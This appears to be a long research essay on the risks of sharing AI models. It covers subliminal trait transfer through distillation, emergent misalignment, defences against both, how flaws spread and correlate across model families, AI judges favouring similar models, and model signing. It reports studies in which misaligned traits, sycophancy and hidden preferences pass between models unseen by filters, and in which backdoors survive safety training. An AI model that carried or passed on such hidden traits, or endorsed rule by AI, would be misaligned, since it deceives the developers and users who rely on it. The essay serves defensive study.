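Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher whatever those outputs are about. The argument is simplest for a student that learns to match numerical outputs. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For an input x, let J(x) be the table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

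Δ = ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d

To find out whether this movement points towards the teacher, we multiply it by d:

Δ · d = η‖J(x)d‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, if their outputs on x agree, stays where it is. Suppose also that the teacher learned the trait in one small training step, d = −ε∇L, where L is the error on the trait. The student's step then also reduces L, by about (η/ε)‖J(x)d‖².

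For example, the student could be the two-weight model from the discussion of merging, which starts at (1.0, 2.0), with a teacher at (1.4, 2.0). Each model answers a question about animals with its first weight and a question about numbers with the sum of both weights. On the numbers question, the teacher answers 3.4 and the student 3.0. One training step on that question with η = 0.5 moves the student to (1.2, 2.2), where it also answers 3.4. The student's answer about animals rises from 1.0 to 1.2, half of the teacher's rise to 1.4, although the student never trained on that question. If the answer about numbers depended only on the second weight, the two models would already give the same answer to it and nothing would transfer.

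The proof requires both models to start from the same weights. Otherwise their tables J differ, the product is no longer a square, and the student's step could reduce the trait. The proof also covers only one small step, but real training takes thousands.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training with a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has three extra, meaningless outputs. A student that started from the teacher's original weights learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, even though it never trained on images of digits.

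In 78% of steps, the student's training also pushed it towards recognising digits. The push was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 between the two directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student matched the extra outputs just as well. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, worked out the equations for many steps and found that part of the helpful square survives. These results support the explanation well for small networks, but language models are far more complicated.

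The theorem also does not determine how much of a trait will pass. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then trained the teacher network to confuse trousers with sandals. The student networks copied only the teacher's outputs for digits. In a narrow network of the simplest kind, the student made the clothing mistake about 41% as often as the teacher. In convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, the student picked up almost none of the mistake.

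### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. The theorem shows only that shared starting weights are sufficient under its conditions, but many researchers concluded that they were necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that preferences can pass between models that don't share starting weights.

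This experiment used two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo, whose variants differ in starting weights, training data or data order. As in the original experiment, students trained on a teacher's filtered numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and how much the probability typically rose for those students.

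| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
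| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with 160 million weights and Pythia with 410 million | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of runs beat every control. Chance would seldom have produced more than about 4%, so the effect is real, but it is very weak. The median rise of 2.5 points covers only the runs that beat every control, so the typical rise across all runs was probably smaller. Occasional rises were much larger, up to 61.1 points between Pythia models that differed in both respects. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

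Shared starting weights helped transfer more than a shared data order did in Pythia, but in OLMo they helped no more than shared data. Models therefore seem able to become similar enough for some transfer in more than one way.

These tests mostly covered preferences for animals, with a few on trees and colours. Most of the detailed work used models with 160 million weights. The 14% is not an estimate of the chance that misaligned values will pass from one company's model to another's.

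Sharing a base model mattered less when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues tested this on 30 pairs of different models, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of them. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up the preference more strongly than it did from a teacher built on its own base model.

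Much of this transfer may depend on animal names. Even if a text never mentions bears, the teacher can give the word "bear" a slightly higher probability at many points, and the student learns from those probabilities. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing 43 animal names from the calculation sharply reduced transfer, and almost eliminated it from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one. A company that filters only the text would miss this kind of signal.

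Preferences can also pass between model families through ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies, by Draganov and colleagues and by Aden-Ali and colleagues, in which this happened with filtered text. The teacher doesn't have to write the text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, in which a teacher scores existing examples and the student trains on those that best match the teacher's bias. Prose can contain hints of a preference that numbers can't, so these results don't show that models from different families share a hidden code.

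Some models are also better at passing on preferences than at acquiring them. Tang and colleagues found that Pythia models saved after 2,000 steps of pretraining could pass a preference to later versions, but acquired almost nothing from them. A model's outputs may therefore influence other models even if they fail to influence a copy of that model.

### What carries the preference

The theorem explains why the student's weights move, but not what changes inside a language model or which features of the numbers cause the change.

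Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector. Adding this fixed list of numbers to a model's internal activity pushes its behaviour in one direction, such as talking about cats. The researchers found that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like such a vector, and that training gives the student a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the student prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the corresponding change in the trained student removed more than half the preference.

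This explanation also helps predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire preferences for those whose vectors worked best on the original model, and preferences for the four whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer. But Tang and colleagues found that this relationship disappeared in Pythia once they controlled for the strength of each teacher's preference.

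Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, disagree more directly. Their students imitated a steering vector only if the researchers had put one into the teacher. When the teacher had an ordinary instruction instead, the students acquired the preference but no matching vector. The two groups mostly used different models, and Blank and colleagues measured activity at the start of the answer, while Hadley and Gultepe measured it throughout. These differences might explain some of the disagreement.

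Hadley and Gultepe think the signal comes from accidental connections inside the model. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If numbers carried preferences through meaningful associations, such as nine with cats, the noise should have weakened the effect. The effect instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Meaningful associations could still contribute, but the experiment is good evidence that they aren't essential.

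The signal may also be as simple as how often certain numbers appear. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher's lists began with each number, then replaced every number in another model's lists with random draws at those frequencies. The new lists had none of the teacher's ordering, but they still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that ordering mattered a great deal in GPT-4.1 nano, so its importance appears to depend on the model.

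These explanations can all be partly right. A teacher might use some numbers slightly more often because of accidental connections, and training on those numbers might push the student's weights towards a steering vector. The explanations conflict mainly over how much each part matters.

### Whether the effect depends on adapters

Most experiments with open models trained the student through an adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the adapter is responsible for the transfer. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, transfer was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when training could change all the weights. The best size, measured by rank (the number of columns in table B), was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Blank and colleagues also saw preferences pass only with adapters.

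Blank and colleagues added that the training needed an adaptive optimiser, a method such as Adam that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They found that with plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients obscured the signal.

Tang and colleagues found counterexamples to both claims. In Pythia with 160 million weights, preferences passed with plain gradient descent, though this needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. They also passed with plain gradient descent and no adapter. Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require adapters or adaptive optimisers, but they may still make it much stronger in larger models. For this reason, a company could reasonably prefer to train all the weights, but it shouldn't rely on this as a safeguard.

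Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the instruction that precedes a conversation. They fine-tuned a Qwen student with the standard instruction that identifies it as Qwen. When tested with the same instruction, the student chose wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure reached at most 19.9% when the instruction identified the student as ChatGPT, and at most 13.1% with no instruction. They conclude that the effect is fragile. This is also a problem for a receiver, because the student may look normal in tests and show the trait only when users have the same instruction as in training.

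### How a well-meaning developer can make a misaligned teacher

A teacher model can become misaligned without anyone intending it. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Later studies found the same effect after training on bad medical or financial advice.

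The company with the better repair model could cause this by accident. Suppose it fine-tunes its model on thousands of old repairs, many of which fixed the fault but left a security hole. The model may repair more faults than before, so the company shares its answers in good faith. The company has no reason to ask a repair model about politics, so it may never discover that the model's other behaviour has changed. However, the experiments used only bad examples, and a real company's data would usually include many good repairs.

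Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how misalignment spreads across topics and tasks. They wrote harmful answers for three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising), and trained a model on one combination at a time. Another language model judged whether each test answer was coherent but misaligned. Misalignment spread more readily to new topics than to new tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Developers who check for emergent misalignment should therefore vary the task as well as the topic.

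They also found that they could easily repair damage they knew about. Training on good answers from almost any one of the combinations brought misalignment close to zero. But these tests measure only visible bad behaviour. Backdoors can persist through safety training, so other hidden flaws might not disappear as easily.

### Which kinds of distillation carry misalignment

Askin and colleagues then used their misaligned models as teachers in three of the distillation methods described earlier. Each student started from the model its teacher had been before becoming misaligned.

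The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

| What the student learned from | Misaligned after training on everyday requests | Misaligned after training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Its own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's text and full probabilities | 71.5% | 28–32% |

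All three methods carried misalignment. (The last figure is a range because Askin and colleagues report slightly different averages in two places.) The second method is the most surprising because the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues suspected at first that the teacher was rewarding the student's occasional bad answers. They had another model filter these out before training, which discarded 15% to 20% of the answers. After the same number of passes through the data, the student still became just as misaligned.

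The everyday requests resembled the test questions much more than a list of numbers would, and a filter can miss a subtly bad answer. Mathematics is a better test of hidden transfer, and the effect there was much smaller, even with more than six times as many examples. Some of the remaining rise might come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken safety training even when the data are harmless. In one test, the teacher supplied probabilities for the correct textbook answers, which no misaligned model had written, and the student still reached 21.8%.

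Another experiment with Qwen3 14B separated the teacher's influence from the text's. When a teacher misaligned in medical tutoring scored answers written by a model misaligned in sports summaries, the student gave bad answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring requests. When the sports model scored the medical model's answers instead, the student gave bad answers to 5.0% of those requests. So if a teacher supplies probabilities, a receiver learns more about its risk by examining the teacher than by reading the training text.

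Some evidence suggests that training on numbers alone can also pass on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) report that GPT-2, a small and old language model, gave sycophantic answers about 94% of the time after training on roughly 250 number lists from a sycophantic teacher. However, they scored the answers with a program that measures how similar two sentences are, which is a poor way to tell agreement from correction. The sudden jump they describe at 250 lists needs to be confirmed with a better test before anyone treats it as a threshold.

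### Reducing the transfer

Filtering, the obvious defence, can achieve little on its own, as the experiments with numbers and with filtered answers show. Paraphrasing the data has had mixed results. Hadley and Gultepe cite a study in which it destroyed the signal, while Askin and colleagues cite others in which traits passed through paraphrased text.

A receiver can instead choose a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. When the student trains only on the teacher's text, this is probably the most useful precaution available. It cut the median rise in Tang and colleagues' Pythia experiments from 35.3 points to between 0.8 and 1.9, but it protects much less when the teacher also supplies probabilities.

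Other defences change the training. Liminal training, which Yanagisawa and colleagues proposed in 2025, penalises the student for moving away from the original model's behaviour, with a penalty that starts strong and gradually fades. It suppressed transfer in small language models. But in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment it reduced the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%, because accuracy caught up as the penalty faded. Removing the part of each training step that pointed towards the trait worked almost perfectly, but this required knowing what the trait was.

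Several other methods also require the developer to know the teacher's trait, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. One is inoculation prompting, which adds the teacher's instruction to the student's training examples. The instruction helps account for the teacher's answers, so the student's weights need to change less to fit them. Another method leaves out of training the few tokens at which teachers with different traits would make different choices. But a developer who knew that a teacher had a harmful trait would probably choose another teacher. Egan and colleagues propose a method for unknown traits, which compares the weight changes from several of a teacher's datasets, and they have tested it on animal preferences.

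Distillation from an aligned teacher can also reverse emergent misalignment. Askin and colleagues distilled misaligned students from an aligned teacher on everyday requests, and all three methods brought the students close to the original model's behaviour. The reversal worked better than the transfer of misalignment had, perhaps because the models had been through extensive safety training before the researchers made them misaligned. Developers can use this approach without knowing the particular trait they need to remove, but they need a teacher they have good reason to trust.

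Nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell how much of this applies to those laboratories' newest models. Cloud and colleagues' largest tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while Tang, Askin, Blank and their colleagues used open models with at most 14 billion weights. Developers of frontier models also mix a teacher's answers with a lot of other data and follow distillation with long reinforcement learning. Either step might weaken or hide an inherited trait. A laboratory could measure this by giving a teacher a harmless preference, distilling the teacher into a new model through its usual process, and checking for the preference after each stage. Outsiders can't run this test because they lack the training process and, in most cases, the teacher's probabilities.

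## How far a shared flaw spreads and when sharing still pays

A company that picks up a flaw by copying, merging or distilling a model can pass the flaw on when it shares the resulting model. The total harm depends on how many agents end up with the flaw and on whether they fail together.

### Chains of copies

Suppose every company that adopts the repair model offers it to k others, and each receiver's checks catch a share d of flawed copies. Each flawed copy then leads to k(1 − d) more, on average. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for infections. With k = 4, the number of flawed copies falls with each round of sharing only if d is above 0.75.

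| Share caught (d) | New flawed copies from each | Flawed copies in the fifth generation | Total over five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1,024 | 1,364 |
| 50% | 2 | 32 | 62 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.7 |

Some flaws fade when a receiver fine-tunes or merges its copy. If a flaw has a chance s of surviving this, each flawed copy leads to ks(1 − d) more. With s = 0.5, the checks have to catch only a little over half of the flawed copies to stop the spread.

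The table assumes that receivers' checks are independent. If they all run the same public tests, a flaw that gets past the first receiver will get past the others too. Suppose the tests always catch 80% of flaws and never catch the remaining 20%. One flaw in five then reaches all 1,024 companies in the fifth generation, so the average number of flawed copies there is about 205. Independent checks with the same average catch rate should be enough to stop the spread, and the average would be 0.3. Receivers therefore benefit from testing in different ways, even if no single company's tests are especially good.

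### Real model families

Few real models spread through long, regular chains. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, of which 13 are quantized versions, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory, and five are fine-tuned. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own, and one has many more than the other. A flaw in that one would have reached a large part of the family, while a flaw in any of the 16 without descendants would have spread no further.

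Downloads are even more concentrated near the top of the trees. Longpre and colleagues found that only 7% of downloads on Hugging Face are of models two or more steps removed from an original. Most flaws that reach many users therefore probably come directly from a popular model's page. The 75% threshold doesn't apply to these flaws, because they can spread without a second generation. If 10,000 companies download a flawed model and each has a 99% chance of catching the flaw, about 100 will still adopt it.

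A central repository also makes it easier to warn people about a flaw. If a hundred companies test the same model independently and each has a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 99.4%. The discovery protects the others only if that company reports the flaw and they see the report before they rely on the model.

Warnings are harder to pass down a chain, partly because the documentation gets shorter. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's documentation is, on average, about twice as long as its child's, and that around 30% of derived models have documentation containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Their trees undercount the receivers, because they include only the parents that developers declare and leave out companies that download a model and never publish what they make from it.

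### One company's decision

A company can compare the gain from a shared model with the risk. Let p be the chance that the model is flawed, g the gain from a sound model, and h the harm from using a flawed one. The model is sound with probability 1 − p, and the company then gains g. If the model is flawed, the company's checks catch it with probability d, and the company keeps its old model and loses nothing. Otherwise it suffers h. Adoption pays on average if

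(1 − p)g > p(1 − d)h

If g = 1, p = 0.02, d = 0.5 and h = 50, the expected gain is 0.98 and the expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.50, so the company's expected net gain is 0.48. The table shows what happens if a flaw does more damage.

| Harm from a flaw (h) | Average result with d = 0.5 | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.48 | 2% |
| 98 | 0 | 50% |
| 500 | −4.02 | 90.2% |
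| 5,000 | −49.02 | 99.02% |

Good checks matter much more when mistakes are expensive to fix. The formula leaves out the drawbacks of checking, however. For example, if the checks wrongly reject 30% of sound models, the expected gain falls from 0.98 to 0.69, and the company's net gain is only 0.19. The old model may have flaws too, so p and h should describe the extra risk from switching. A company that couldn't survive a loss of 50 shouldn't use averages to decide whether to switch.

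The hardest number to estimate is p. For accidental errors, a company might base its estimate on how often similar models have turned out to be faulty. That record is a poor guide to planted backdoors, because an attacker has more reason to put one in a model that many people will use.

This calculation also shows how a flaw can spread even if every company decides sensibly. With h = 50, adopting the model is worthwhile for any company whose checks catch more than 2% of flawed models. But if each adopter offers the model to four others, flaws keep spreading if the checks catch less than 75% of flawed models. Better checks would also protect the next companies in the chain, but the company that pays for them gets only its own share of the benefit.

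### Why the group's answer can differ

In the example, a company has a 2% chance of receiving a flawed model and a 50% chance of missing the flaw, so the chance of adopting an undetected flaw is 1%. If 100 companies each use a separate model with this risk, one company fails on average. If all 100 share one model, there is a 1% chance that all fail and a 99% chance that none does, so the average is still one.

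The two arrangements stop being equal if failures do more harm when they happen together. Suppose the harm is the square of the number of companies that fail at the same time, so that two failures are four times as bad as one. For separate models, the expected harm is the variance of the number of failures plus the square of the average:

100 × 0.01 × 0.99 + 1² = 1.99

For one shared model it is 0.01 × 100² = 100, about 50 times as much.

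| Arrangement | Average failures | Chance of any failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 1 | 63% | 1.99 |
| Ten models, each used by ten companies | 1 | 9.6% | 10.9 |
| Two models, each used by 50 companies | 1 | 2% | 50.5 |
| One shared model | 1 | 1% | 100 |

Most of the benefit of variety comes from the first few models. Ten models reduce the expected harm by 89%, and adding the other 90 reduces it by only nine more percentage points.

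The result depends mainly on the assumption that harm grows faster than the number of failures. This is plausible if customers of a failed company would normally switch to another, or if all the companies need the same few engineers to repair the damage. But harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. If all 100 companies hold the same secret, one leak may do as much damage as a hundred. The expected harm then depends on the chance of at least one failure, which is 63% with separate models and 1% with a shared one.

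The calculation also assumes that the companies fail at the same time. An error on 29 February would affect them all that day. But if the flaw appears only in an unusual kind of project, one company will probably come across it first and can warn the others.

Finally, the example assumes that the shared model is as likely to have a flaw as each separate one. But a hundred companies could pool their testing budgets and examine one model far more thoroughly than any of them could examine its own. If harm grows as the square of the number of companies affected, the shared model's risk would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02% for its expected harm to be no greater than that of the separate models.

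Sharing can become a net loss for the group even if harm grows more slowly than the square of the number of simultaneous failures. With the numbers from the previous calculation, 100 companies that adopt one model have an expected gain of 98. If the harm of s simultaneous failures is 50 × s, their expected harm is 50, which leaves a net gain of 48. If it is 50 × s^1.15, their expected harm is just under 100 and the group loses slightly. The companies may adopt the model anyway if the extra harm falls on their customers or the public, because each company still expects to gain 0.48.

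### Losses without any failure

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a more accurate model can leave everyone worse off even if nothing goes wrong. In its example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can either rank the candidates itself, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

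Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by 0.5 if a firm produces the ranking itself, and by 0.46 if the algorithm does. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 2.241 | 2.229 |
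| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore use it and get 2.236, less than the 2.241 they would have had with their own rankings. When they share a ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice, but using its own ranking would give it a chance of spotting that the first firm passed over the best candidate.

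The loss in this example is only about 0.25%, and it disappears if the algorithm is clearly better. If each mistake multiplied the probability of the algorithm's ranking by 0.4, both firms would get 2.269. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of accuracy the firms have, some more accurate algorithm will harm them, but not that every more accurate algorithm will. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The effect also requires firms to compete for something that only one of them can have. Companies that repair their own software don't compete for faults to fix, so this effect gives them no reason to avoid a common repair model.

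Kim, Garg and colleagues tested these ideas in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using 20 language models to score real CVs for real job descriptions. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model, three quarters of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 firms chose models at random, about 20% of applicants still got none, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

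The results of a second simulation, in which firms competed to fill their vacancies, were more favourable to sharing. Of the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one. Firms did best with the latest model from each developer because those models were more accurate than a random selection, although their mistakes were also more similar. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model, since the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

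### How often different models make the same mistakes

Companies lose less protection by sharing one model if separately developed models would make the same mistakes anyway. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with a common architecture or developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

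*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement, with 87% of wrong models choosing the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

These figures probably overstate how much of the agreement comes from shared flaws. A tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models, even if they learned the subject separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, made a better comparison by allowing for how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted other models. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and also measured how differently the models wrote. Their measure uses file compression:

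distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Here C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of the two models' texts, and C(xy) is the size of both texts compressed together. If two texts compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately and 180 together, the distance is 80/120 = 0.67. Texts with many patterns in common compress better together, so the distance between them is smaller. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that came from how often each character appeared.

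Pairs of models that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for making the same mistakes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, while pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086. The score was almost the same whether the texts were close in meaning (0.141 for the closest pairs) or far apart (0.139 for the furthest). A group that wants models with different weaknesses could choose ones that write differently, but the relationship is fairly weak, and even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would predict.

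Forecasting gives a higher figure, but much of it may reflect uncertainty about the events rather than flaws the models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance therefore have identical errors on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes during training.

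*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, by Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), comes closest to measuring what a group loses by using one model. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, and models from four different families had one of 0.40. The number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth is roughly

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5 for copies of one model.

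Training on human preferences seems to be part of the cause. In two versions of the Tulu 3 model, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 and from 0.47 to 0.75. But the study is narrow. Most of its models had 7 to 9 billion weights, and its questions had two possible answers and were about common misconceptions, which are especially likely to lead models to the same wrong answers.

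The same correlations show how much separate models might help the 100 companies in the earlier example. If harm grows as the square of the number of failures, the expected harm with correlation ρ is 1.99 + 98.01ρ. This is 69 for a correlation of 0.68 and 41 for 0.40, so switching to different families of models would reduce the harm by only about 40%.

I expect a larger reduction for most hidden flaws. The measured correlations come from ordinary mistakes on hard questions, which many models get wrong because they learned from similar texts. Two unrelated developers are much less likely to plant the same backdoor or mishandle the same date. This applies only to models that don't share a base model. Nobody has yet measured how often rare, serious flaws coincide in models from different developers, which is the most important missing input to the calculation.

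### Models that judge similar models

Shared mistakes also make it harder for one AI model to check another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models judge the answers of other models without seeing the correct ones. They measured the similarity of two models by how much they agreed beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

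similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

For example, if two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

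All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the other models' accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. This is partly because a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

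Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and neither shows what caused the trend. Even so, a company that uses an AI model to check a shared model should assume the check will miss more flaws if the two are related.

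### Why publishers can't recall a flawed model

A developer that finds a fault in a model it has published can only delete the original and ask people to stop using their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that there is no way to roll back every existing copy, because people may have stored the model locally or posted it elsewhere. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once, but a flawed update can also break it for all of them.

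Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that repairs to an open model work only if its users choose to install them. The framework recommends more caution before release, including acting on warning signs earlier than the developer of a closed model would need to. Its authors include staff of Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models, so the advice comes partly from a developer that would have to follow it.

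Recall is harder still when other models have been built on the flawed one. Suppose each model's developer warns those who built directly on it, and 80% of them act on the warning and pass it on. Four steps down, only 41% of developers (0.8⁴) receive the warning and act on it. A repository's operators would do better if they could contact every developer directly, but they would need to know which models were related. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models as an area for research.

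A developer who receives the warning may still find its model hard to repair. Replacing the base model with a corrected version means repeating the fine-tuning or merging that followed. The publisher could instead release the repair as weight changes for others to add to their copies. This might work for copies that have changed little, but in others the later changes could interfere with the repair. A distilled student can't use such a repair if its architecture differs from the teacher's, and its family tree may not even include the teacher.

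Knowledge that agents share as text can be hard to withdraw too. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used message boards to pass on what they had learned, and when one channel was deleted, a replacement appeared within days. This suggests that removing one channel may not stop agents from sharing, but the case doesn't show how a flaw in weights would spread, because the agents shared knowledge and not weights. Ferrarotti and colleagues warn more generally that agents which learn faster from one another will also pick up bad behaviour faster.

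### Adopting a model in stages

Since recall is unreliable, it makes sense to limit the number of copies until people have some experience with a model. Suppose ten of the 100 companies adopt the shared model first and the other 90 wait. If the model has a flaw, there is a 90% chance that it shows up during the trial and only ten companies fail. Otherwise, all 100 adopt the model and fail together later. With harm that grows as the square of the number of failures, the expected harm is

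0.01 × (0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 100²) = 10.9

This is as low as with ten separate models, and nobody has to train the other nine. If the trial takes one month and the model stays useful for a year, the group loses 7.5% of the gain to the delay. The companies would have to agree on who goes first, because each would rather let the others take the risk.

Each company can also reduce the harm to itself by keeping its old model ready. If it can switch back quickly enough to reduce the harm from 50 to 5, the expected harm in the original calculation falls from 0.50 to 0.05. A fallback helps most when damage builds up over time, as it does with poor repairs, and much less once the model has leaked customers' data.

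Staged adoption works best against flaws that appear in ordinary use. A trial in June won't reveal an error that occurs only on 29 February, and a backdoor may not appear until the attacker uses it. For such flaws, the 90% in the calculation could drop close to zero, putting the expected harm back near 100.

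## How well a receiver can check a shared model

A trial reveals only the flaws that appear during it, so receivers also need ways to find flaws before they adopt a model. They can check where the files came from, test the model on ordinary tasks, and search it for backdoors and hidden objectives.

### Where the model came from

A developer can sign a model so that receivers can tell whether anyone has changed it. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works with Sigstore, a system for signing software:

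1. The developer's computer reduces the model's files to a hash, a short string of characters that would be completely different if even one weight changed.
2. The developer signs the hash, and a public log records the signature and the signer's identity.
3. The receiver computes the hash of the files it downloaded, compares it with the signed one, and checks that the signature belongs to the developer it expected.

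*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a common tool for signing models of any size. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), receivers still have to set up the signature check themselves.

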